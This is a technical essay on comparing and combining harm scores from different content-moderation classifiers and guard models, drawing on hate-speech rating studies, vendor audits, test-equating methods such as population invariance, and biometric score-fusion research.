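In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used the same scale to compare language models with human raters. They had nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the ten questions about the 70 reference comments, each of which had more than 200 human annotations. They fixed the comments' hate scores and the items' difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings, and then estimated how strict each model was.

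All nine models were less strict than the median human, meaning they marked comments as hateful more readily. In a larger group of 33 models, more capable models tended to be stricter (a correlation of 0.52).

A single strictness correction for each model is not enough, because in 30 of the 90 combinations of model and item, the model's ratings differed significantly from what its overall strictness predicted. All nine models applied the general "hate speech" label more readily than expected, and most were less likely than expected to find dehumanization, violence or genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest, from reading examples, that the models interpret the severe items more literally than people do. A developer who changes a guard model's question from "Is this hateful?" to "Does this call for violence?" may therefore need a different correction.

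The models' strictness also varied with the group a comment targeted. On a larger set of 5,990 comments, all nine rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than their general strictness predicted, while most rated comments about gay people as less hateful than predicted. Question order affected the ratings of the four least capable models. When the list of questions began with genocide instead of sentiment, GPT-OSS 120B's odds of choosing a more hateful answer fell by nearly half.

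Agreement among models doesn't show that their ratings form a good scale. The models agreed well on the violence item (0.76), but their five answer options were out of order, so a higher answer didn't reliably mean a more violent comment. A scale that Sachdeva and Boudol built from the models' ratings alone ranked comments much as the human scale did (rank correlation 0.92), but it placed the most severe items much further apart. An operator could therefore use language models to rank candidate anchors cheaply, but should have people rate the severe ones.

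The study covers one mostly English corpus, with one response from each model per comment. Its method also needs answers to several questions, while a moderation API returns one score per category. An operator would have to link that score to the comments' hate scores using the same methods that link any two scales.

### Choosing the most informative texts

Items that a model always passes or always fails provide little information about its ability. In the Rasch model, the information from one attempt is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of passing. This is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.16 when it is 20% or 80%, and about 0.01 when it is 99%. One attempt at an item that the model passes half the time therefore provides about as much information as 25 attempts at an item that it passes 99% of the time.

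In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) apply this idea in a method called Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which tests language models on skills such as refusing harmful requests. They ran each candidate item 40 times on each of nine reference models, and kept it only if at least one model passed it between 20% and 80% of the time. This left 183 to 416 items in each of four categories. The ranking of the items by difficulty hardly changed when they removed any one reference model and recalculated the difficulties (the rank correlation was at least 0.978).

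These items test language models, not classifiers, but an operator could use a similar rule and favor texts that at least one reference classifier scores between 0.2 and 0.8. The operator should also keep some clear-cut texts, because a link has to cover the whole range of scores.

The study also shows that anchors can be too easy to measure a new model's ability precisely. The nine reference models' abilities to refuse harmful requests were between −0.76 and 1.05. A new model, Falcon-H1R-7B, was well above that range, and few anchors were hard enough to locate it. Its estimated ability was 4.91 from an adaptively chosen subset of the anchors and 3.60 from all of them. The researchers then generated 50 items near the limit of its ability, ran them on the reference models to put them on the same scale, and got a new estimate of 3.28. Similarly, if a new classifier scores almost every anchor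 near 0 or 1, the operator should look for more texts that it scores between those extremes.

### How many people should rate a close case

Borderline texts are also the hardest for people to rank. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted images, user requests and chatbot responses into five ordered levels of risk. Three annotators then compared pairs of items and chose the riskier item in each pair or called a tie.

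| Gap between the two items | Annotators agreed with the dataset's order | Tie | Annotators reversed the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 61.8% | 22.4% | 15.8% |
| Two or more levels | 80.2% | 14.0% | 5.8% |

When both items came from the same level, annotators judged them equally risky only 67.6% of the time. Errors in the levels, as well as in human judgment, may explain this. The levels for requests and responses came from the combined verdicts of three guard models, including Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4. These levels are unreliable anchors for linking either of those two models, because the model's own verdicts helped set them.

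Close cases need many raters. If 60% of people would call text A worse than text B, a majority of three raters would rank A as worse only 65% of the time. This rises to 85% with 25 raters and 98% with 101. Four ratings per comment, as in most of the Berkeley corpus, can be enough to estimate a link across thousands of comments, but not to decide whether a single comment belongs above a threshold. The heavily rated reference comments are better for that.

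### An archive of Perspective scores

A site that has no saved Perspective scores when the service closes can still use a public archive. Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues collected Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 public datasets, which they have since published. Each record has an identifier and six scores, including toxicity and threat, but not the text. In 2028, a developer could download the original datasets, use the identifiers to match each text to its Perspective scores, score the same texts with a new classifier, and link the new classifier's scale to Perspective's.

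The archive includes 39,564 comments from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. Each has both a human-measured hate score and a Perspective score, so a developer can compare a new classifier's scores with both.

The archive preserves Perspective only as it was in mid-2026. Google retrained the model over the years without giving users a version number, so a site that chose its threshold in 2021 was using a different scale. Some of the original posts may also have disappeared. If platforms deleted the most abusive ones, the remaining anchors will be too mild.

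Another problem is that the mix of texts reflects which datasets were available. A third of the scored texts come from one dataset, Civil Comments. Some other datasets contain sentences made from templates, and two German datasets appear twice. A developer should therefore remove the duplicates and select the datasets closest to its own traffic. Some languages are almost entirely missing because Perspective doesn't support them. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using the archive only for comparisons with past results, and using human labels or calibrated open classifiers for new evaluations.

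### What spoils anchors

Public anchors can end up in a vendor's training data. Detoxify, a popular open classifier, was trained on data from three public competitions by Google's Jigsaw unit, one of which was based on Civil Comments. A classifier trained on the anchors might give hateful anchors 0.98 but equally hateful new comments only 0.85. An operator who used the anchors to set a threshold of 0.95 would then miss the new comments. To check for this, an operator can have people rate some new texts alongside the old anchors. If the classifier gives different scores to old and new texts that people rated equally severe, training on the anchors is a likely cause.

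Anchors also become outdated as language changes. The Berkeley team collected its comments in 2019, so they contain no slurs about COVID-19. The team used a dictionary to mark known slurs in its model's input, so adding a new slur to the dictionary could help the model recognize it. Other classifiers don't use that dictionary, so testing them on new slurs requires new anchors. Old anchors may also need new ratings, because words can become more or less offensive.

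Finally, some anchors behave differently for one classifier than for others. Test makers have a similar problem when equally able people from two groups have different chances of answering a question correctly, which they call differential item functioning. Their usual screening procedure can be adapted to classifiers:

1. Sort the anchors into bands by their human severity scores.
2. In each band, count how often the classifier flags texts of the kind under suspicion, and how often it flags other texts.
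3. Combine the bands into a single odds ratio.
4. If the ratio is far from 1, have people read the texts and look for the cause.
5. Remove faulty anchors, recompute the link and repeat the check.

Suppose an operator suspects that a classifier is too quick to flag comments about Muslims:

| Human hate score | Comments about Muslims flagged | Other comments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
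| 1 to 2 | 80 of 100 | 65 of 100 |

The standard way to combine the bands is the Mantel–Haenszel formula:

odds ratio = Σ(AD / N) / Σ(BC / N)

In each band, A and B are the numbers of comments about Muslims that the classifier flags and doesn't flag, C and D are the corresponding counts for other comments, and N is the total number of comments. The ratio here is (18 + 14) / (8 + 6.5), or about 2.2. Test makers commonly treat a ratio above about 1.9 as large.

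A large ratio doesn't always justify removing the anchors. If raters misunderstood a comment, or one classifier received only part of it, that anchor should be removed. But if the classifier really scores comments about Muslims more harshly, it will do the same on live traffic, and removing those anchors would make the link look more accurate than it is. The operator should keep them and check whether this kind of comment needs its own link.

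### Public and secret anchors

Keeping anchor texts secret helps stop vendors from training on them, just as exam boards keep questions secret so that candidates can't memorize the answers. But outsiders can check the ratings and reproduce the link only if the anchors are public. The UC Berkeley D-Lab release of the hate speech corpus even includes each rater's estimated strictness.

Anchors are also hard to keep secret with a hosted classifier, because the operator has to send each one to the vendor to get a score. Hartmann and colleagues asked Perspective not to store their texts, but a customer can't easily verify that a vendor complies. Operators can avoid this risk by running open guard models on their own computers.

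A reasonable compromise is to publish some anchors, keep the rest secret, and replace part of the set regularly. New anchors can join the existing scale if their raters also rate some of the old ones. The Berkeley team paid each rater $7 to rate 20 ordinary comments and six reference comments. At that price, getting 200 ratings for each of 100 new anchors would take 1,000 raters and cost $7,000.

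## When classifiers measure different things

A link can be very precise and still mislead, because it matches how many texts two classifiers flag and ignores which ones. Suppose a site runs 10,000 comments through classifiers A and B, and an equipercentile link gives it thresholds at which each flags 3%:

| | B flags | B doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| A doesn't flag | 200 | 9,500 | 9,700 |
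| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Each classifier flags only a third of the comments the other flags. If the site replaced A with B, it would remove as many comments as before, but A would have let two-thirds of them through. The link's standard error doesn't measure this disagreement. The difference between the two flag rates has a standard error of √400 / 10,000, or 0.2 percentage points, and a sample of 100,000 comments would reduce it to 0.06 points without changing the overlap. Overall agreement is 96%, which also looks reassuring despite the small overlap in flags.

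If the two sets of scores followed a bell-shaped joint distribution, an overlap of a third at a 3% flag rate would correspond to a correlation of about 0.69, close to the 0.66 between Perspective's toxicity score and the Berkeley hate scale. Even at a correlation of 0.866, the usual minimum for a concordance, the overlap would be only about 55%. These figures are rough because harm scores are rarely bell-shaped.

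Reading the 400 disputed comments can show whether the classifiers are making random errors or measuring different things. Suppose the 200 that only A flags are mostly swearing, and the 200 that only B flags are mostly coded insults about ethnic groups. On a gaming forum of the same size with twice as much swearing and half as many coded insults, the same link would have A flagging 500 comments and B only 200, so even the totals would no longer match.

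### What the comparative audits found

For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about 5 million queries to five commercial services in 2024. They used four English datasets, each split evenly between hateful and harmless texts, and chose the categories from each service that best fit each dataset. It is especially useful to compare Civil Comments, which contains mostly explicit abuse, with the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), which focuses on stereotypes and implied hate.

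| Service | Civil Comments: false alarms | Civil Comments: misses | SBIC: false alarms | SBIC: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

On Civil Comments, OpenAI's classifier flagged five times as many harmless texts as Perspective did, but on SBIC it flagged fewer than half as many. Raising OpenAI's threshold to match Perspective on Civil Comments would therefore widen the gap on SBIC.

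Some of the errors come only from badly placed thresholds. On ToxiGen, a partly synthetic dataset of implied hate, Perspective missed 75.4% of hateful texts. But its area under the ROC curve, the chance that a random hateful text scores higher than a random harmless one, was 82.9%, so a lower threshold would have caught many more. On a dataset of short, explicit posts, Google's service had an area of 52.2%, barely above the 50% expected from random scores, so no threshold could fix its errors.

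The auditors also read about 2,000 of the errors. Neutral sentences that merely named a group made up 27% of Microsoft's false alarms but 6% of Perspective's. Harmless uses of slurs made up 23% of Perspective's false alarms but 5% of Google's. The services therefore react to different features of a text, regardless of what their categories are called. Some of the errors may reflect how the datasets define hate, since the auditors disagreed with the dataset's label for up to 13% of the false alarms they read from any one service.

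Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems: Perspective, the moderation endpoints of OpenAI and Mistral, and four general-purpose language models. They wrote roughly 1.3 million English sentences from templates, which removed most of the variation between texts. Each sentence combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, and a hateful, neutral or positive phrase.

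Average scores ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's endpoint. A link would correct this gap if it were only a difference of scale, but the classifiers also ranked the sentences differently. Mistral's endpoint scored positive sentences about white nationalists above 0.99 and hateful sentences about "woke people" at 0.943 on average. OpenAI's endpoint scored the same two groups of sentences at 0.02 and 0.417. Any rescaling that preserves each classifier's order would leave this disagreement in place.

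Slurs caused similar disagreements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored positive sentences containing racial slurs against Black people between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's endpoint scored them between 0.018 and 0.142. A policy could reasonably ban a slur in any context, which is close to what Claude does, or permit it when the sentence isn't hostile, which is close to what OpenAI's endpoint does.

Template sentences probably exaggerate the effect of group names, because they contain little else that could affect a classifier's score. The study also had no human ratings, so it shows how much the systems disagree but not which one is right. Fasching and Lelkes are now comparing the scores with people's perceptions, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*.

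In a smaller study, *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) tested OpenAI, Perspective, Google's Natural Language service and a service from Clarifai. They used public comments that mention a gender, ethnicity, disability or sexual orientation, and 1,147 Reddit comments that three students labeled as left- or right-leaning. For each service, they flagged every comment that scored above 0.5, then measured how much the share of flagged comments differed between groups. OpenAI had the largest gaps and Google the smallest. All four services had their largest gaps on sexual orientation.

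*Lost in Moderation* reached nearly the opposite conclusion about OpenAI, which seemed the least biased when the auditors swapped one group's name for another in the same sentence. Both results can be correct. A swap leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged, whereas Achara and Chhabra compared different comments, and those about one group may really be more abusive. A threshold of 0.5 is also stricter on some services than on others. Google's service flags so much that there is less room for a gap between groups, and Achara and Chhabra found that raising the threshold to 0.7 could make a service look fairer or less fair.

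They also asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to paraphrase the comments. OpenAI, Perspective and Clarifai no longer flagged most of the Reddit comments they had originally flagged. In a manual check of 300 harmful comments from all the datasets, paraphrasing had made only 35 harmless, so the scores depend heavily on wording as well as meaning.

### Perspective's loosely defined construct

To decide whether two classifiers measure the same thing, an operator needs to know what each is supposed to measure. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann and colleagues argue that Google never defined toxicity well enough for anyone to check. Google's definition depends on whether a comment is likely to drive people out of a discussion, but toxic comments can also draw people in. The paper cites an experiment in which removing toxic content from people's feeds made them spend less time on social media.

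The labels also don't match the definition, which requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave. Under their instructions, annotators could label a comment toxic if it met either condition. A rude joke that everyone enjoys wouldn't meet the definition but could still be labeled toxic. Google also defined attributes such as insult and threat in one sentence each, without explaining how they relate to toxicity or to each other.

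Researchers nevertheless used the toxicity score to study hate speech, political incivility and the safety of language models. Hartmann and colleagues report a test by Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025), who compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of Congress with human judgments of incivility. The best F1 score at any threshold was 0.33, so rescaling the scores could not have improved the result. An F1 of 0.33 could mean, for example, that a third of the flagged tweets were uncivil and that the flags caught a third of all uncivil tweets.

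Perspective did better when tested against its own definition of toxicity. *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021) asked crowdworkers to label tweets using Google's definition, tuned a threshold on 600 of them, and got an F1 of 0.63 on the rest. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because F1 depends on the base rate. But *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) points to a similar mismatch. On American news programs, Perspective's scores didn't reflect the differences people perceived between civil and borderline speech, and it often treated the mention of an identity as incivility.

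The criticism also applies to Perspective's competitors, most of which published less about their methods. A new vendor's "toxicity" score may correlate well with Perspective's because the vendor trained on the same public datasets. That would make the link between the two scores more accurate, but it wouldn't make either one a valid measure of what a particular site wants to remove.

### Testing whether a link holds in every subgroup

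To test population invariance, the requirement that a link be the same in every subgroup, an operator computes the link once for all texts and again for each subgroup, then measures how far apart the results are. The standard measure, from Dorans and Holland, is the root-mean-square difference:

RMSD(x) = √( Σ w_j × [e_j(x) − e(x)]² ) / σ

Here x is a score on the old classifier. The overall link converts x to a score e(x) on the new classifier, and subgroup j's own link converts it to e_j(x). w_j is subgroup j's share of all texts, and σ is the standard deviation of the new classifier's scores.

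Suppose a publisher's comments are 80% English and 20% German. A score of 0.80 on the old classifier corresponds to 0.70 on the new one across all comments, but to 0.74 for the English comments and 0.54 for the German ones. The weighted squared differences from the overall value are 0.8 × 0.04² and 0.2 × 0.16², which sum to 0.0064. The square root of that sum is the root mean square difference (RMSD), 0.08. If the standard deviation σ is 0.20, the RMSD is 0.4 standard deviations.

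The result is easier to interpret as a change in the number of comments flagged. If 5% of German comments score at least 0.54 on the new classifier but only 2% score at least 0.70, a publisher using the overall link would flag 60% fewer German comments than before.

Dorans and Holland's other measure averages the squared differences over the whole score range before taking the root. It suits exams, where every score matters to someone. For harm scores, it can be small even when the subgroup links differ at the threshold, because most comments score near 0, where the links may agree closely. An operator should compute the RMSD at the threshold it plans to use and check the sampling error, since 1,000 comments from this publisher would include only 200 in German, and perhaps ten of those would be above the threshold.

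Whether a link differs between subgroups can depend on how the subgroups are chosen. The National Council on Measurement in Education's bibliography *SLE related Publications 2010 2022* (2026) summarizes a study of people who retook a professional licensing test. The link was essentially the same for repeaters and first-timers, but when the researchers divided the repeaters by which version they had taken before, the links differed substantially. Similarly, a comparison of English and German comments could miss a difference between political and sports comments within each language.

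A link can also pass the test and still be unsound. *Anchor Test Type and Population Invariance* found that an anchor with the wrong content produced equatings that were poor but very consistent across subgroups. A link between classifiers A and B, which agree on only a third of their flags, would pass a comparison of English and German if both languages had the same mix of swearing and coded insults.

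### Languages, dialects and faces

Perspective's treatment of German would probably fail the test when linked to a classifier that scores languages more evenly. In a sample of 10,000 tweets, Nogara and colleagues found that the German originals scored higher than their English translations by a median of 0.085, while Italian tweets scored about the same in both languages. At a threshold of 0.7, a site would remove about ten times more tweets using the German scores. Subtracting 0.085 from every German score wouldn't solve this, because the gap was much larger for high-scoring tweets. (Some of that pattern is to be expected, since the tweets with the highest German scores include those whose scores are too high by chance.)

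A correction for each language fails when the errors within a language go in both directions. Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, give examples from English as people write it in India:

| Sentence | Perspective's toxicity score |
|---|---|
| A Hindi insult followed by "let it go!" | 0.10 |
| The equivalent English insult followed by "let it go!" | 0.97 |
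| "You are a Tamilian!" | 0.74 |
| "You are a Californian!" | 0.17 |

Lowering the threshold for Indian users far enough to catch the Hindi insult would also remove harmless mentions of Tamilians, people from the state of Tamil Nadu. The insult appears in an otherwise English sentence, so software that sorts comments by language might well use the English link for it.

Comparisons within one language can still be reliable. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) compared political parties in 26 countries using GPT-4.1, then repeated the analysis with Perspective's scores. The differences between parties were consistent across both sets of scores, but a difference between stronger and weaker democracies was not. The paper attributes this to Perspective scoring text too low in less widely supported languages, which are more common in the weaker democracies.

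Biometrics researchers have measured the same problem on a much larger scale. In a 2019 report on demographic effects in face recognition, NIST tested 189 algorithms. At a fixed threshold, false match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while missed match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. False match rates tended to be highest for African and East Asian faces and lowest for Eastern European ones, though several algorithms from Chinese developers had low rates for East Asian faces.

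A threshold that gives 1 false match in 10,000 for one group could therefore give 1 in 100 for another. The pattern also depends on the developer, so two vendors with the same false match rate for one group may have very different rates for another, and no single adjustment for a group will work for every vendor.

### Separate links, a limited table or no link

An operator that finds such differences can compute a separate link for each language and harm category. This corrects differences that a single link would average out, and it is practical when the groups are few and large. The publisher in the example would use a threshold of 0.74 for English comments and 0.54 for German ones.

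However, the data requirements grow quickly. Thirteen categories in five languages need 65 links. The same comments can serve every category, but if a classifier flags only 0.1% of them in a category, the operator needs 30,000 comments in each language to get 30 flags. Separate links also require a reliable way to sort comments by language, which is difficult for dialects and comments that mix languages.

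More seriously, a separate link preserves the old classifier's bias. If the old classifier scored German too high, the threshold of 0.54 would make the new one flag the same excessive share of German comments. A publisher that wants to treat the languages equally should set each threshold using labeled comments in that language.

A concordance table with stated limits takes less work. The best-known example converts between the SAT and the ACT, the two main US college admissions tests. The tests' publishers based the 2018 version on scores from about 590,000 students in the class of 2017 who took both. In that version, an ACT score of 30 corresponds to an SAT score of 1370. The tests overlap heavily but differ in content, and the publishers caution that a converted score doesn't exactly predict how a student would do on the other test. Students who take both may also differ from those who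 take only one.

A table for classifiers could likewise give a site a reasonable starting threshold. It should list the kinds of content and languages it covers, the date, the overlap in flagged texts, and the RMSD at common thresholds. People may copy the number and ignore the limits, especially if software converts scores automatically. The SAT and ACT are also unusually well suited to such a table, because their total scores correlate at about 0.9.

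Refusing to link scores is right when they measure different quantities, such as confidence and severity, or when reviewers find that the disputed texts belong to different kinds of harm. Virginia declined to link scores in the school subjects where its old and new tests differed too much. But a site that changes vendors still needs a new threshold, and without a link it may keep the old threshold of 0.8, which is usually worse than an imperfect conversion. Refusing to link therefore helps only if the site can label enough of its own content to choose the new threshold directly.

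If the two classifiers flag mostly the same comments, a limited table for each major language is a sensible start for most sites changing vendors. Reviewers should then read a sample of the comments that only one classifier flags. If most of the comments flagged only by the new classifier break the site's rules, and most of those flagged only by the old one don't, the site may prefer the new classifier's judgment to a closer match with the old one.

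## Combining scores from several vendors

An operator with two classifiers can also keep both and combine their scores into one, which is called fusion. Biometric systems have long done this with products whose workings are secret. A border agency might buy a face matcher from one vendor and a fingerprint matcher from another. Each matcher compares the traveler with a stored record and returns a number, and a separate fusion module combines the two numbers into one score. The module needs only those numbers, so the same design would work for moderation APIs.

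### Normalizing the scores

The two numbers may cover different ranges, or even run in opposite directions, so the module usually normalizes them before adding them up. Nandakumar (2005), in *Integration of Multiple Cues in Biometric Systems*, describes the usual formulas:

| Method | Normalized score | Effect of one extreme score in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max | (s − min) / (max − min) | Squeezes all other scores together |
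| Z-score | (s − μ) / σ | Shifts the mean μ and inflates the standard deviation σ |
| Median–MAD | (s − median) / MAD | Almost none |
| Tanh | ½ × [tanh(0.01 × (s − μ_H) / σ_H) + 1] | Very little |

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the scores from their median. μ_H and σ_H are a mean and standard deviation that give less weight to extreme scores. Nandakumar's version ignores the outermost 5% of scores.

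Suppose a guard model's log-odds run from −8 to 4 in a sample, except for one text at 16. The outlier doubles the range from 12 to 24, so min-max scaling puts every other text between 0 and 0.5. Scores between 0 and 1 can't contain such outliers, but min-max scaling leaves them almost unchanged. Adding two vendors' scores afterward therefore still wrongly assumes that scores with the same range are on the same scale.

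Median–MAD has a different problem with harm scores. If Azure gives more than half of a site's comments a severity of 0, both the median and the MAD are 0, and the formula divides by zero.

All four methods fail when a vendor changes its score range, unless the operator estimates the parameters again. Suppose a classifier's scores have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and the vendor switches from a 0–1 scale to 0–100. A text that scored 0.5 now scores 50, which raises its z-score from 2 to 332. Its tanh score can't exceed 1, but it rises from 0.51 to 0.999. With correct parameters, ordinary texts stay between about 0.48 and 0.52, so this vendor would dominate every sum. New parameters fix the problem if the vendor only stretched or shifted the scale. They don't fix it if the vendor squared its scores, because these formulas can't undo a change in the shape of the distribution.

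### Experiments with simple sums

Jain, Nandakumar and Ross (2005), in *Score normalization in multimodal biometric systems*, tested these methods on the faces, fingerprints and hand shapes of 100 users. In Nandakumar's detailed results, the fingerprint matcher alone accepted about 83.6% of true matches when it wrongly accepted 0.1% of non-matches, averaged over 40 random splits of the data.

| Normalization | Sum of the three scores | Highest of the three scores |
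|---|---|---|
| None, apart from aligning the directions | 98.3% | 46.7% |
| Min-max | 97.8% | 67.0% |
| Z-score | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| Median–MAD | 84.5% | 83.7% |
| Tanh | 98.5% | 86.9% |

Adding the three matchers' scores helped a lot, but normalizing them first made little difference because their raw ranges happened to be similar. Normalization mattered much more when the highest score was used as the combined score, because without it the matcher that returns the largest numbers determines most of the results.

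Median–MAD did badly because most fingerprint scores were close to zero. Their MAD was tiny, so dividing by it gave the fingerprint nearly all the weight. Harm scores often cluster near zero too, so a robust formula may be a poor choice for them. In a separate test, a single false fingerprint score at twice the true maximum lowered the acceptance rate under min-max by 3% to 5%, while outliers did not significantly affect tanh.

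The gains from fusion are probably close to a best case, because the researchers paired hand images with other people's faces and fingerprints, which assumes that the matchers' errors are unrelated.

Snelick and colleagues (2005) ran a larger test, using commercial face and fingerprint systems and about 1,000 people. *Evaluation of Selected Biometric Fusion Techniques* (Ulery, Fellner and colleagues, 2006) reports that fusion beat either system alone in this test, but that the systems were already so accurate that little improvement was possible. Min-max followed by a simple sum worked well for places such as airports, where the system knows little about each user. Weights fitted to each user worked better for places such as offices, where the same people return often.

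### NIST's large study

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues tested fusion for NIST in *Studies of Biometric Fusion* (2006), using police records of about 187,000 people, three face matchers and three fingerprint matchers. They measured how much fusion reduced missed matches compared with the better of the two inputs, at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Combination | Reduction in missed matches |
|---|---|
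| One face and one fingerprint | 64–85% |
| Two different fingers | 48–90% |
| Two stored prints of the same finger | 45–72% |
| Two fingerprint matchers on the same images | 8–33% |
| Two face matchers on the same images | 10–13% |

Using two moderation APIs to score the same comment is similar to the cases in the last two rows. The larger gains came from new data, so a site might benefit more from adding user reports or an account's history than from adding a second text classifier.

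*Effectiveness of Score-Level Fusion* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2006) shows why a second fingerprint matcher adds so little. One matcher gave the lowest possible score to 0.22% of true pairs of left thumbprints. A second matcher recognized 99.5% of all true pairs at the 1-in-10,000 setting, but less than a quarter of those the first had failed on, because both had trouble with the same images. In a separate comparison of 14 matchers, fusing any of the three most accurate with another matcher produced no statistically significant gain over the more accurate one alone.

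### Likelihood ratios and logistic regression

The NIST team compared eight ways of combining scores. The six that add or multiply scores did as follows. (For harm scores, true matches correspond to harmful texts and non-matches to harmless ones.)

| Rule | Data needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Product of likelihood ratios | True matches and non-matches | Consistently the best |
| Logistic regression | True matches and non-matches | Nearly as good |
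| Product of false match rates | Non-matches only | Nearly as good |
| Weighted sum with fitted weights | Both kinds, scored by every matcher | Nearly as good |
| Sum of z-scores | A small sample of non-matches | Inconsistent |
| Sum of raw scores | None | Good only for similar inputs |

Likelihood-ratio fusion converts each score to a likelihood ratio, as in calibration, and multiplies the results. If two classifiers' scores for a comment have ratios of 4 and 10, the combined ratio is 40. On a site where 2% of comments are harmful, a comment with that ratio has a 45% chance of being harmful. The Neyman-Pearson lemma shows that no rule can catch more harmful comments at a given false-alarm rate than one based on the true combined ratio.

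Multiplying the ratios gives the true combined ratio only if the classifiers' scores are independent both among harmful texts and among harmless ones. Suppose the second classifier is a copy of the first and also returns a ratio of 4. The product is 16, which implies a 25% chance of harm, but the copy adds no evidence, so the real chance is still 7.5%.

Logistic regression can correct for this double counting. The operator has people label texts that both classifiers have scored, and fits

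ln(odds of harm) = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂

where z₁ and z₂ are the two scores' log-odds. If the classifiers are copies, the fit can split the weight between them, and the estimate stays at 7.5%. The NIST team modeled each matcher separately instead, and found that terms combining several matchers' scores almost never made a significant difference.

These methods beat a simple sum by the most when the inputs differ in accuracy or in the shape of their distributions, as face and fingerprint scores do. When one matcher scored two index fingers, the choice of method hardly mattered. Two vendors' harm scores usually differ in both respects, so logistic regression is a better default for an operator who has labeled data. Fixed weights can perform badly. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) normalizes three signals of risk in a conversation and adds them with default weights, but the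 sum's area under the ROC curve is only about 0.60, where 0.50 is chance. The paper keeps the sum for diagnosis and uses another method as its main detector.

An operator with few harmful examples could multiply the classifiers' false-alarm rates, which is the same as adding their common scores on the false-alarm scale. A text with scores of 2 and 1 gets a total of 3. A single score of 3 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but about 0.8% of harmless texts would total 3 or more even if the classifiers were independent, so the operator has to measure the false-alarm rate again for the combined score.

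The other two rules combined the matchers' decisions. One accepted a pair if either matcher did, and the other only if both did. One of these rules was usually near the top and the other was the worst of the eight, but NIST's main report and its appendix contradict each other about which was which. The "either" rule was almost certainly the one that did well, because it can't do much worse than the better matcher alone if each matcher gets half of the permitted false matches. The bad rule did much worse than that in one test, where its results coincided with those of the face matcher, which accepted 72% of true matches, while the fingerprint matcher alone accepted 98.1%. Flagging a comment when any classifier flags it can therefore work well if the operator makes each threshold stricter.

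### A file format for score distributions

A fusion module needs information about how each vendor's scores are distributed. The international standard ISO/IEC 29159-1 lets vendors provide this information without revealing their algorithms. ISO/IEC (2010) describes a system in which one vendor supplies a face matcher, a second a fingerprint matcher and a third the fusion module. Each matcher comes with a file describing the distribution of its scores, and the module reads these files when it starts. ISO/IEC confirmed the standard in 2021, and it remains current.

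Moderation vendors could publish a similar file:

| Biometric file | Possible equivalent for harm scores |
|---|---|
| Product | Model version and date |
| Test database and its quality | Source and language of the texts, and the policy that the labelers applied |
| Direction of the scores | Direction, whether they measure confidence or severity, and special values such as 0 for "not assessed" |
| Number of comparisons | Number of harmful and harmless texts |
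| Distribution of the scores | Separate distributions for harmful and harmless texts, by category and language |
| Whether the vendor has normalized the scores | Whether the vendor has calibrated the scores, and at what base rate |

Current documentation contains much less than a fusion module would need. Any-guardrail's page *duo guard*, for example, lists an F1 score of 0.79 on OpenAI's moderation dataset and a false-alarm rate of 2.8% on XSTest, both at the model's own threshold. A fusion module would also need the distribution of scores above and below that threshold.

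Some services, such as Azure Content Safety and Bedrock Guardrails, don't report a likelihood of harm, so *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark of guard models, used only yes-or-no verdicts. But a verdict also has a likelihood ratio. If a classifier flags 75% of harmful texts and 2% of harmless ones, a flag has a ratio of 37.5 and the absence of one has a ratio of about 0.26. The same approach suits reasoning guards whose scores are nearly all 0 or 1.

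The ISO/IEC standard leaves the choice of normalization and fusion rule to the system's designer. It also does not provide for joint distributions, which describe how often two matchers give particular scores to the same item. The standard calls this "often a minor limitation", because designers often assume that a face and a fingerprint are independent. The limitation is bigger for classifiers that score the same text, and no vendor could supply the joint distributions alone. Vendors could instead publish their scores for each text in a shared public dataset, as Hartmann and colleagues did for Perspective. Anyone could then see how often two classifiers make the same mistakes.

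### Why shared errors matter

Suppose three classifiers each flag 1% of harmless texts and miss 25% of harmful ones. Their combined error rates depend on how often they are wrong about the same texts:

| Rule | Error | Always the same texts | Independent | Never the same texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if any one flags | False alarms | 1% | 2.97% | 3% |
| Flag if any one flags | Misses | 25% | 1.6% | 0% |
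| Flag if at least two flag | False alarms | 1% | 0.03% | 0% |
| Flag if at least two flag | Misses | 25% | 15.6% | 0% |

As with the highest of several category scores, the false-alarm rate under the first rule can't exceed the sum of the separate rates, here 3%. To know the actual rate, an operator has to measure it. *ReAP* (2026), which monitors robots for failures with two separately calibrated alarms, measures it by testing the combined alarm on new data.

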